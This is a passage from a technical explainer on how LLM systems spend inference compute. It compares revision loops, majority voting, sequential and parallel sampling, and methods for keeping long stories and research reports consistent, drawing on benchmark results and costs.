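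Another rule is to stop when the drafts no longer change much in meaning. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this in June 2026. A small program converts each draft into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The change between drafts is

dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

where eₜ is the embedding of draft t. The value is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as the meanings move apart. The loop stops when d is below 0.06 twice in a row. The program runs locally, so the check uses no paid tokens.

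One of the questions was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the right answer was "no". The first four drafts had 16, 82, 110 and 162 words. The loop stopped at the fourth because the changes between successive drafts had shrunk from 0.144 to 0.027 to 0.007. A loop that stopped only at a cap of six drafts would have written two more.

Shrivastava compared this rule with others on 60 questions that require facts from several passages. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and critiques and also scored the quality of the answers from 0 to 1. Shrivastava applied every rule to the same saved drafts, so random differences between drafts could not favour one rule. The table compares the rules with always writing six drafts, which scored 0.670.

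| Stopping rule | Average number of drafts | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| All signals, with a judge after every draft | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best draft, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

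Stopping after two small changes in a row saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed cap of three drafts saved more. The small-change rule always requires at least two rewrites, even if the first draft was already good. Waiting for critic approval saved nothing because the loop ran to six drafts every time. Asking a judge after each draft stopped the loop earliest among the rules that revised at all, but the judge's calls brought token use to more than twice that of writing all six drafts.

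No stopping rule scored higher than keeping the first draft. Some later drafts were much better, and picking the best one for each question would have raised quality by 0.115, but none of the signals identified them. The first draft's advantage may not carry over to long texts or stronger models, because short factual answers give revision little to improve and an 8-billion-parameter judge is a noisy measure of quality.

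## Is revising better than sampling several answers at the same cost?

Many experiments compare a revision loop with a single answer, which favours the loop because it uses more tokens. In the previous section's example, a draft and one round cost $0.114, which would also pay for two drafts and most of a third. If the loop does better than one answer, the critique may have helped, or the model may only have benefited from a second try. To separate these effects, researchers have to compare the loop with parallel sampling on the same budget.

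### How voting turns a budget into accuracy

Parallel sampling is simplest when a program keeps the most common final answer, a method that researchers call *self-consistency*.

Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers all differ from one another. With three attempts, at least two are right 35% of the time, so the right answer wins the vote. In another 43% of cases only one attempt is right, so all three answers differ and a random pick is right a third of the time. This brings overall accuracy to about 50%. With five attempts it is about 71%.

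If the wrong attempts all give the same answer, voting instead lowers accuracy, from 40% with one attempt to 35% with three and 32% with five, because it selects the most common answer whether or not it is right. Real models lie between these extremes. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, found that a seven-billion-parameter model solved 67.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one sampled answer and 74.4% with a vote over 16.

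### Thirty-six comparisons at equal token cost

Junlin Wang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that voting often beats more elaborate methods on a comparable budget, but they used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no significance tests. Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026 with 150 questions from each of two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of competition mathematics. He tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

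Each model first answered every question 16 times. Mirzaei drew random subsets of these answers to calculate how accurate a vote would be with any number of answers from one to 16. Mirzaei then compared each method with a vote that used the same number of generated tokens, counting the tokens in critiques and reflections. For example, the largest model generated about 2,600 tokens per competition problem over three rounds of Self-Refine, so the comparison was with a vote over about five answers.

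There were seven methods:

- a single step-by-step answer
- a single answer with a plan written first
- Self-Refine
- Reflexion, in which the model judges its own answer and, if it finds it wrong, reflects and tries again
- a forced version of Reflexion that always reflects and retries three times
- best-of-N, in which the model writes eight answers and picks one
- a debate among three copies of the model

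The largest model ran only four of them, which makes 36 comparisons in all. No method reliably beat voting, and in ten comparisons the method did reliably worse. All ten involved Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or best-of-N, three methods in which the model inspects its own output. These three scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons. The table shows the percentage of problems that Self-Refine solved.

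| Model size and benchmark | Single answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, school | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5 billion, competition | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion, school | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3 billion, competition | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 billion, school | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7 billion, competition | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine used about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer and got the same score. For the largest model, it scored 3.6 and 6.3 percentage points lower than the vote, and forced Reflexion scored 5.5 and 10.1 points lower.

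Ordinary Reflexion looked better because the smallest model judged its first answer correct on every question and never retried, so Mirzaei was in effect measuring a single answer. A loop that lets the model decide when to revise can therefore stop revising unnoticed unless the developer counts how often it runs.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The comparisons share the same questions, so they aren't independent, and only two of the ten losses remain significant after correcting for all 36 tests. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points, so a small benefit from revision is still possible. A limit of 1,024 tokens per call also cut off some long solutions, which hurts a method that returns one answer more than a vote over several. On the 109 competition problems where the largest model always gave a readable answer, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from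 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant.

Counting input tokens would probably have widened the gap, because critiquing and revising take the draft as input, while independent attempts take only the question. The more important limitations are that all the models were small and every question had one short, checkable answer.

### Counting answers or choosing among them

Mirzaei used best-of-N for a cleaner test of how well models judge their own answers. The model chose one of its eight answers, and a program chose the most common of the same eight. The program's choices scored higher for every model on both benchmarks. They led by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the smallest model, 5.3 and 17.3 for the middle one, and 2.0 and 1.3 for the largest, where the lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

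The smallest model picked the first listed answer about three-quarters of the time, which suggests it was hardly judging them. Larger models did better mainly because their choice matched the majority vote more often. When the model and the vote disagreed and one was right, the model was right at most a third of the time, even at seven billion parameters. Mirzaei notes that a verifier trained to judge answers has beaten voting at about this size, so the weakness may come from a lack of training in judging.

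### Why a second attempt explores less than a fresh one

Revising an answer often gives a worse result than a fresh attempt, even though the reviser has the same information plus an earlier answer. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested three explanations in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*.

One study tested reasoning models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on 30 competition mathematics problems and 167 programming problems. Each model made up to eight attempts, either independently or in a sequence where it could see its last answer or all its earlier ones. For independent attempts, the study chose the final answer by vote in mathematics and picked the program that passed the most tests in programming. For sequences, it used the last answer. Independent attempts did better overall. In mathematics,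 the plain instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its answer.

Independent sampling might have done better because of the vote, not because the attempts were independent. To test this, Gu and colleagues applied the same selection step to the answers in the sequence. This did not help in mathematics. It narrowed the gap in programming, because it recovered correct programs that a later attempt had broken, but did not close it. Even a perfect selector left a gap in mathematics, so the sequences must have contained a correct answer less often than the independent samples did.

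Another possibility was that earlier answers hurt the model by making the prompt longer. To test this, the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of the programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of the problems with the most added code and 62.2% with none.

That left the explanation that a model explores fewer solutions once it has seen one. Several observations support it:

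- **More similar answers:** On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, independent programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.877, and programs written after seeing the last one averaged 0.963.
- **Less thinking:** Models that could see several earlier answers used far fewer thinking tokens, although nothing limited them.
- **Repeated mistakes:** On one problem whose answer was 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in its seventh attempt and again in its eighth, with nearly the same reasoning.

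In the clearest test, Gemini 2.5 Flash saw some of its earlier programs and then wrote new ones independently. Seeing earlier programs helped when it wrote only one new program, but when it wrote many and only the best counted, it did better without seeing any. An earlier answer can therefore improve the next attempt while making a group of attempts less varied.

Good feedback partly made up for this. When the sequence received error messages from every test, including the hidden ones used for grading, it did as well as parallel sampling for two of the three models. Real users rarely have such complete feedback. The comparison also matched the methods by number of answers, not by cost. The sequences probably used fewer output tokens because the models reasoned less, so the gap might be smaller at equal cost.

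### Getting out of a rut by switching models

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, September 2026) measured how quickly sequences of attempts get stuck. It defines an *attractor* as a set of answers that a process rarely leaves after entering. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of the sequences entered an attractor within the first four steps. The methods included Self-Refine, and the benchmarks covered mathematics and games.

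An attractor does no harm if its answers are right. To estimate the harm, the researchers compared pairs of sequences from the same model on the same question. They concluded that at least 7.7% of attractors contained only wrong answers even though the model could have reached a right one.

Their remedy sends each call to a randomly chosen model, because they expect different models to get stuck in different places. In earlier experiments with hints, Jiang and colleagues found that three Llama models mostly got stuck on different questions. On olympiad problems, 57.1% of Self-Refine sequences by GPT OSS 120B got stuck within four steps. When two weaker models took some of the calls, the figure fell to 33.4%.

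The mixed sequences also produced at least one right answer on 3.3 percentage points more problems than the same number of independent attempts by the same mix of models. This is the best evidence so far that revising can find right answers that parallel sampling misses.

However, coverage only helps a user who can recognise the right answer. Mixing models made the sequences switch away from right answers more often, as well as from wrong ones, so the final answers were no better at first. A schedule that balanced the mix against the strongest model raised one method's final accuracy by 2.2 points on olympiad problems. That method was already a hybrid, in which each new answer draws on several earlier ones.

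### The comparison in dollars

Token counts don't reflect differences in price, and many experiments leave out the cost of choosing among answers. Yang, Li and colleagues counted the cost of every call in SELF-POT, an October 2026 benchmark of 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. Five low-cost models attempted them, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered each task once for comparison.

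In the revision method, the model criticised its answer, then rewrote it once unless it had approved the answer in its critique. Only two of the five models used this method, because the others could not fit an answer and a full critique into their context. The table shows the mathematics results for one of the two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Method | Correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.7% | $0.051 |
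| One round of revision | 80.0% | $0.096 |
| Two answers, vote | 78.3% | $0.098 |
| Three answers, vote | 83.3% | $0.144 |
| Three answers, the model picks | 86.7% | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 |

At about ten cents, revision solved one more problem than voting between two sampled answers. But a two-answer vote is a weak baseline, because the program kept the earlier answer in a tie, so the second could help only when the first was unreadable. Sampling three answers in parallel did better than revision but cost more. Revision, voting among three answers, and using a judge with three answers each cost about 1.3 or 1.4 cents per percentage point of accuracy, so neither revision nor sampling was clearly better value for this model.

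These figures come from only 60 problems, so each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points. Revision corrected two of Flash's 14 wrong answers and made none of its 46 right answers wrong. One of the two corrections only replaced an answer that had run out of tokens. Revision corrected none of Qwen3-Next's 29 wrong answers and made one right answer wrong, so it lowered that model's accuracy. With a budget of ten cents per problem, asking Claude Opus 5.5 once would have given better results.

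On the programming problems, the method of choosing mattered more than the number of answers. Each problem came with a few public examples of correct input and output. When a program kept whichever of two answers passed more of these examples, the five models together solved 31 more problems than with one answer, and still solved all the problems they had solved before. GLM-5's share of problems solved rose from 66% to 81%.

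With three answers per problem, at least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 combinations of model and problem across the five models. Using the public examples to choose among the answers gave 453 correct programs, while asking the model to choose gave 376. Many of the losses occurred because the model ran out of tokens or never named a choice, and keeping the first program in those cases raised the total to 437. Revision hardly affected programming, since Flash already solved 99% of the problems with one answer.

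### Work that cannot be undone

Revision hurt results most in the app workflows. Flash completed 48.7% of them when it worked straight through and 34.4% when it reviewed its progress after every two steps. The drop was statistically significant even after correcting for all 44 comparisons in the study. The reviews also raised the cost from 2.0 to 3.0 cents per task.

Each action in these workflows changes the state of the apps, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The benchmark also did not allow a model to start again, so the review could not compare two finished attempts or return to an earlier version. It could only add advice to a task already under way. Because the two conditions were separate runs, the results do not show whether particular reviews caused particular failures.

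Parallel sampling also had to change for these tasks, because a model can't carry out several versions and keep one. Flash instead wrote two or four plans, picked one and carried it out. This raised its success rate slightly, to 51.2% with two plans and 50.6% with four. Three weaker models did worse with this method, often because they failed to produce a plan in the required format.

### Combining parallel drafts with revision

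*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of how to divide a budget between sampling and revising. It tested PaLM 2, a Google model of that period, on competition mathematics. A sequence of revisions tended to work better on easy problems, where the first answer was usually on the right track. On harder problems, the model was more likely to need a different approach, and independent attempts were often better.

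Their system sorted problems into five levels of difficulty and used the mixture that had worked best at each level. With about a quarter of the computation, it outperformed the usual method, in which a trained verifier picks the best of many independent answers. No method helped much on the hardest problems.

Snell and colleagues' results call for caution for two reasons. They first had to train their model to revise, since prompting alone did not work. They also estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 sample answers and did not count the compute this took. A real system would need an estimate that takes much less compute, or the savings would disappear.

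*Parallel-Distill-Refine*, the 2025 method of Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, uses both approaches on every problem. It repeats three steps:

- **Parallel:** The model writes several drafts independently.
- **Distill:** It condenses them into a summary of limited length, which can record where the drafts agree, where they contradict each other and what remains unsolved.
- **Refine:** It writes the next drafts with the request and this summary in view, and the cycle starts again.

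The last cycle produces only one draft, which is the answer. In the researchers' example, the model writes eight drafts, then four, then one.

At the previous section's prices, with a request of 500 tokens, drafts of 2,000 tokens and summaries of 500 tokens, this 8-4-1 arrangement would cost about $0.68, half of it for the first eight drafts. That is 3.6 times the $0.186 cost of two ordinary rounds of revision. But the user would wait 140 seconds in both cases, because the model writes the drafts in each cycle at the same time.

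The main experiments compared Parallel-Distill-Refine with one long chain of thinking tokens, using the same number of path tokens for each. The largest gains were 11 percentage points on the AIME 2024 competition problems and 9 on AIME 2025. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 76.9% of problems with a single long chain, 81.5% by repeatedly rewriting one answer and 86.7% with Parallel-Distill-Refine.

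Parallel-Distill-Refine mainly saved time. Plain sequential rewriting gave the best accuracy for the total tokens used, since it discards no drafts. At a total of 442,000 tokens, 17 rounds of rewriting reached 90.4% accuracy and Parallel-Distill-Refine reached 90.6%. Only 172,000 of the parallel method's tokens were path tokens, so the user would have waited less than half as long.

The summary is the method's weak point. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers allowed only wrong drafts into it, more so for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rose when they allowed only correct ones. This fits the finding of Gu and colleagues, since the model relies on whatever it is shown when it writes the next drafts. An eight-billion-parameter model using the method also solved about five percentage points more problems after reinforcement learning that included these steps than after ordinary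 training.

### Which problems deserve more attempts

A budget often has to cover many problems, and a developer then has to decide which of them deserve extra attempts. One common rule gives harder problems more. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, showed in November 2026 that this is often wrong. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the plan already includes k independent attempts, one more attempt raises the chance of success by

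p(1 − p)ᵏ

After three attempts, a fourth adds about 1 percentage point if p is 1%, 10.5 points if p is 25%, and 0.1 points if p is 90%. An extra attempt therefore helps most on problems of middling difficulty. As the budget grows, the p at which an extra attempt helps most gets lower, so giving harder problems more attempts works well only when the budget is large or the problems are fairly easy overall.

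Bae found at least 13 papers whose methods give the hardest problems the most attempts. On sets of problems that a model mostly solved, the best rule of this kind achieved half or more of the possible gain over splitting attempts equally. On hard sets it achieved at most 13% of that gain, even when it used the true success rates.

A system that can check answers can do better, because it stops working on a problem after solving it. With records of how a related model had done on the same problems, one such system raised the share of the hardest set it solved from 14% to 27%. Without such records, no method did better than trying the unsolved problems in turn. The analysis assumes independent attempts, but an attempt can be a whole revision loop if each loop starts afresh.

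### Texts that cannot be put to a vote

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared revision with different alternatives. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues compared Self-Refine mostly with a single answer, which used much less compute. The Parallel-Distill-Refine study compared its method with one long chain that took as long but used less compute. Revision looks weakest in the experiments of Mirzaei and of Gu and colleagues, which compared it with several independent answers combined automatically.

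Sampling several answers is a strong rival to revision only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same, or can test them. Two essays on the same subject will never match word for word, so there is no majority to count. A user with several drafts has to pick one or ask a model to pick, and Mirzaei expects that revision may well do better than this weaker alternative. The 2023 Self-Refine experiments provide some direct evidence: human judges tended to prefer the loop's output to all four of ChatGPT's independent answers. That result is old, and nobody has repeated Mirzaei's full comparison on prose.

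The table uses the earlier calculation about requirements to make a rough comparison between two options that cost nearly the same, choosing among four drafts and doing two rounds of revision. It shows each option's chance of producing a text that meets every requirement, again assuming that each round fixes 60% of the unmet requirements and breaks 1% of the met ones.

| Method | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
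|---|---|---|
| One draft | 35% | 12% |
| Best of four drafts, with a perfect checker | 82% | 40% |
| Two rounds of revision | 74% | 55% |

With ten requirements, sampling has a small advantage. With 20, few drafts are free of faults, so revision does better.

Real drafts are also less independent than assumed in the table. If extra drafts bring only two-fifths of the expected gain, as in Vasileva's tests, four drafts would succeed about 54% of the time with ten requirements and 23% with 20. Both rates are well below those for revision.

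The calculation for revision is also optimistic, because it assumes a critic that works from an explicit list of requirements. At the much poorer rates from Lee and colleagues' data for a model without such a list, two rounds of revision would leave the text worse than the first draft, and sampling would be the better use of the money even with a mediocre judge.

A system can also combine the two methods, using each where it works best. Many texts contain facts with one right answer, such as a date or a total taken from a source document. The model can extract each fact several times, and a program can keep the most common answer. The model can then write a single draft around these facts and revise it for tone and completeness.

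## How do systems keep a long document consistent from beginning to end?

In a consistent document, later pages can't contradict a fact stated on the second page. The plans that researchers have found inside models mostly extend only a few words ahead. Systems for long documents therefore write an outline, notes or a full draft that later model calls can read.

### What goes wrong in one pass

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted contradictions in long stories. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then searches each story for contradictions in plot and timeline, characters, setting, factual details and style, and must quote the conflicting passages. In one story, a patient was called Michael Johnson in his hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. The table shows some of the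 results for two multi-step writing systems, SuperWriter and DOME, and for models answering in a single pass.

| Model or system | Average words | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| SuperWriter | 6,036 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
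| DOME | 8,399 | 1.03 | 0.84 |

For most models, the number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. GPT-4o had as few contradictions per story as GPT-5, but only because its stories were about a seventh as long.

Contradictions about dates or geography appeared, on average, about 30% of the story's length after the original fact, or 2,700 words later in a 9,000-word story. Slips in narrative perspective appeared after only about 5% of the story's length. A critic that reads one page at a time could catch a slip in perspective but would usually miss a contradiction about dates or geography.

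The true number of contradictions is probably higher. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, their checker found 55% of them and two professional web novelists found 17%. The novelists read all 200 stories within two days and were paid a dollar per story, so they might have done better with more time.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used 100 of the same prompts, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and revised instructions. Counted the same way, single-pass stories by GPT-5.6 Luna had 5.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, about 50 times the figure for the older GPT-5. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so only comparisons within one study mean much.

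Wan and Chen also found that models often missed the requested length. When they asked for 10,000 words in one pass, only 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the target, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Outline first, then write

One method is to have a first model call write an outline that lists the sections, their contents and often their lengths. Later calls each write one section, with the outline in the prompt. The outline sets the order of the material and makes it less likely that two sections repeat each other. Each section call also has to produce only a few hundred or a few thousand words.

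*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) traces the practice of planning a text before writing it to neural story generators of 2018 and to Plan-and-Write in 2019. Another 2019 system, Plan, Write, and Revise, let users take part in planning, writing and revising, and user studies found quality gains of 10% to 50%. Re3 (2022) added repeated prompting and revision, and DOC (2023) used more detailed outlines.

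Most studies judge only the finished text, so they cannot show whether a better outline produced it. Song scored outlines and texts separately for seven methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four of them plan in different ways:

- SuperWriter lists paragraphs and gives each a word count.
- CogWriter plans in blocks and then revises the plan.
- Dome, the DOME system tested by Li and colleagues, uses a five-act structure.
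- StoryWriter invents events and arranges them into chapters.

The other methods were a single call, a single call with an instruction to think step by step, and a two-round version of Self-Refine. The methods were applied to single chapters, sets of ten chapters and whole books. The table shows the average scores, with outlines marked out of 5 and texts out of 10.

| Method | Outline | Text, all lengths | Text, whole books |
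|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | 4.36 | 6.50 | 5.89 |
| CogWriter | 3.65 | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| Dome | 3.59 | 5.57 | 5.78 |
| StoryWriter | 3.55 | 5.74 | 5.50 |
| Self-Refine | 3.03 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| Step-by-step call | 2.95 | 5.93 | 6.22 |
| Single call | 2.76 | 6.07 | 6.22 |

All four planning systems produced better outlines than the other methods, but only SuperWriter produced better text on average than a single call. On whole books, where a plan should matter most, all four scored below the single call. Rank correlations between outline scores and the corresponding text scores were only 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

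This does not show that outlines are useless. Song had each method extract an outline from an existing text and then had the model expand it into a new text, whereas a normal user starts from a short request. Song suggests that the single call benefited from working directly with a finished source. Some planning systems also ran with important parts switched off, including SuperWriter's refinement stage.

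The numbers are also uncertain because each whole-book average covers only three texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged its own writing, and people checked only four of its ratings. In an appendix that reports outline scores from a larger sample, CogWriter ranks last instead of second. The safest conclusion is that a good outline does not guarantee a good text, so developers should check the two separately.

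### Section by section with a running summary

An outline written before the draft omits any details the model invents while writing. Suppose a model makes the gardener left-handed in chapter 3 of a detective story, and the killer in chapter 9 turns out to be left-handed. If the model writes chapter 9 from the outline alone, its input will not include the detail that makes the gardener a suspect.

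One way to pass on such details is to show each call everything written so far, but then the prompt grows with every section. Many systems keep a running summary instead. Singh (2026), in *RH-RAG*, describes a version for confidential documents, which runs small open models on an organisation's own computers. It works as follows:

1. A planner reads summaries of the source documents and writes an outline, with a search query for each section.
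2. A writer receives the plan for one section, the five most relevant source passages, a one- or two-sentence summary of the previous section and a running summary of the whole document so far.
3. A checker splits the new section into separate claims and compares each with the sources.
4. If the sources support at least 80% of the claims, the system accepts the section. Otherwise it searches again and rewrites only the unsupported sentences, up to three times.
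5. After accepting a section, the system updates both summaries and moves on.

The 80% threshold means that a section with 20 claims can pass with four that the sources do not support. Singh reports better factual grounding and coherence than in systems that retrieve passages and answer in one pass. The tests covered 60 books, financial reports and court cases. GPT-4o compared the texts, and two automatic measures estimated how well the texts matched their sources.

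Wan and Chen point out that each update to a running summary rewrites it from scratch, and may drop a detail that seems minor until a later chapter needs it or change a fact without anyone noticing. They argue that a fixed outline has a related weakness, because details the model invents while writing one chapter cannot constrain the next.

The NSTAgent system still fixes its outline before writing. It records the invented details separately in a structured list: the current state of each character, past events that the outline does not mention, and promises to the reader, such as a clue that needs an explanation. In each chapter call, the model receives the request, the outline and this list, but no earlier prose, though it can search or reread earlier chapters. A program rejects a chapter that misses its target length by more than 20%. After writing a chapter, the model adds or replaces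 entries in the list and removes promises fulfilled in the chapter.

Wan and Chen compared this system with a running summary, using the same outlines and story lengths of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Model and method | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured list | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
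| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured list | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The structured list helped more as the stories grew longer, but even at its best it left about seven contradictions in the last 10,000 words of a 100,000-word story. At 10,000 words, single-pass stories had 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words with DeepSeek and 8.0 with Luna. An outline with a running summary made almost no difference for DeepSeek at that length and a modest difference for Luna.

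The judge could not reliably read a whole book. In an earlier test, it reported only two and a half times as many contradictions in stories five times as long. The table therefore counts only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, which the judge compared with everything before them. The judge belongs to the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the structured list also did better with Luna on long stories.

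To see which parts of the system helped, Wan and Chen removed some of them when DeepSeek wrote 20,000-word stories. Without the list, the rate rose from 8.4 to 9.4 and the model left more plot threads unfinished. The rate rose to 9.8 when the model could not look back at earlier chapters. The models used a tool for correcting earlier text at most about twice per 100,000-word story, so the gain came mainly from avoiding contradictions while writing.

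At 100,000 words, a story cost about the same with either method, $1.32 with the structured list and $1.39 with the summary. At 10,000 words, a story cost $0.17 with the structured list and $0.02 in a single pass.

### Revising a rough draft as research comes in

A factual report also has to include information that the model does not have when it starts. *Deep research agents* are systems that search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, describe a Google system that begins with a draft of the whole report. The name comes from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text at once, but the system uses the ordinary model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has these steps:

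1. The model writes a research plan and a rough draft, mostly from what it already knows.
2. It reads the draft and the plan and writes a search question about a gap.
3. It searches the web and condenses the results into an answer.
4. It revises the draft, adding or correcting information.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 20 times.
6. A final call writes the report from the plan and the full history of answers and revisions.

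The draft therefore guides the search, but the last call can recover a fact that a revision dropped. The system also improves individual steps by generating variants, for example five search questions at a time, and merging them. It critiques and revises the final report once.

Han and colleagues compared several versions with OpenAI's Deep Research on 205 requests from various industries and on DeepConsult, a set of business questions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won.

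| Version | Industry requests | DeepConsult |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool | 35.0 | 19.6 |
| Plan, search, write once | 39.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, with variants and critique | 60.9 | 59.8 |
| The same, with a draft revised after each search | 69.1 | 74.5 |

Most of the gain came from the variants and critique, while the evolving draft added 8 and 15 points. The draft version makes extra calls, but they do not fully explain its lead, because with nine search steps it scored 4.2 points higher than the version without a draft did with 20.

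Gemini 1.5 Pro judged these comparisons. Han and colleagues chose it after people had rated 200 reports from their system against OpenAI's. Its ratings matched the human ratings 60.8% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 69.0% of the time. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human ratings only 47.8% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would pull win rates towards 50%, but a preference for Gemini's style could raise the scores of a Gemini-based system.

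### Gathering everything, then writing once

Prateek (2026), in *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover*, argues for writing the report only at the end. This system, also built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, revises its research plan instead of a draft. It writes a plan, generates a search query and has three copies of the model with different settings answer it. Another call merges the answers and adds them to a shared record of all the research. The model then rereads the plan and the record, changes the plan if necessary and estimates how complete the research is. Once the estimate reaches 90%, one call writes the whole report.

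Prateek expects a single final pass to give the report one tone and one line of argument, because the writer sees all the evidence at once. It is also much cheaper and faster. Rewriting a 5,000-token report in full after each of 20 searches would generate 100,000 tokens, which would cost $2.00 at the Opus 5.5 prices in the cost section and take about 33 minutes. A single final pass would cost $0.10 and take less than two minutes.

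The system scored 46.21 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks in English and Chinese. A model judge compares each report with a reference report. Prateek's previous system, which researched subtopics in parallel, had scored 34.72. Perplexity's research agent scored 40.46, Claude's 45, OpenAI's 46.45 and Google's commercial Gemini agent 49.71. The leading system, from the search company Tavily, scored 52.44.

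Nobody has tested the Google draft system and Prateek's system on the same tasks. The Google system did better against OpenAI's agent, winning about 70% of its comparisons, while Prateek's system scored slightly below the agent. But the tasks and judges were different, the Google system used more variants, and Prateek left out the critique of search answers to save time.

The comparison within Han and colleagues' study is more useful. Their version without a draft also gathers all its material before writing the report, and adding the draft improved the results with the same model and judge. This supports the evolving draft, although finding better information also raises the score. Prateek's argument about tone and flow remains untested because the study does not compare a single final pass with revision.

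### What happens when agents revise a finished report

Rewriting a report can also damage it. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five deep research agents, including OpenAI's and Perplexity's, to revise their own reports. For each question, experts had listed the points a good answer should cover. A model simulated a user who asked for one missing point in one condition and a change of format in another. In a third condition, the prompt only told the agent to reflect and revise.

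The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes. But on average, 31% of the points the report had already covered became weaker or disappeared after a request for new content, and 21% did after a request about format. For example, if a report covers 12 of 20 points and the user asks for one more, the agent will probably add it and damage three or four others. Coverage fell for four of the five agents after requests for new content, and for all five after requests about format, even though format requests should not have affected the content.

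After being told to reflect, Perplexity's agent also returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. Over four versions of each report, the agents lost changes that users had asked for earlier. By the fourth version, Perplexity's agent satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to that point.

When a request asked for more missing points at once, coverage rose and the share of damaged points fell. A developer can therefore expect one request with all the corrections to do less damage than a series of small ones.

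Chen and colleagues also tried turning the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, and giving the revision to a separate model that is good at following instructions. With OpenAI's agent, the share of damaged points after requests for content fell from 29.6% to 16.1% with the plan and 10.7% with the separate reviser. Coverage rose by 2.2 and 5.1 points instead of falling by 3.7. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 26 and 30 points, compared with 22 points without these fixes.

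These agents had their earlier reports and the user's feedback but not necessarily their research notes, whereas the last call in the Google system can draw on every search answer. That difference may be one reason the agents lost so much. People checked that the simulated feedback was realistic, but models scored the reports. The agents mostly used smaller models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, so stronger models may do less damage.

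### A quality gate between versions

A system can check a draft before releasing it and revise only the weak parts. *GEIS* (Zhang, Hu and Ou, 2026) describes a system for writing encyclopedia articles that does this. It plans the sections, writes a full draft, and then audits the draft's structure, factual consistency, clarity and suitability for the reader. It expands thin sections, cuts repetition and adds missing evidence before it delivers the article.

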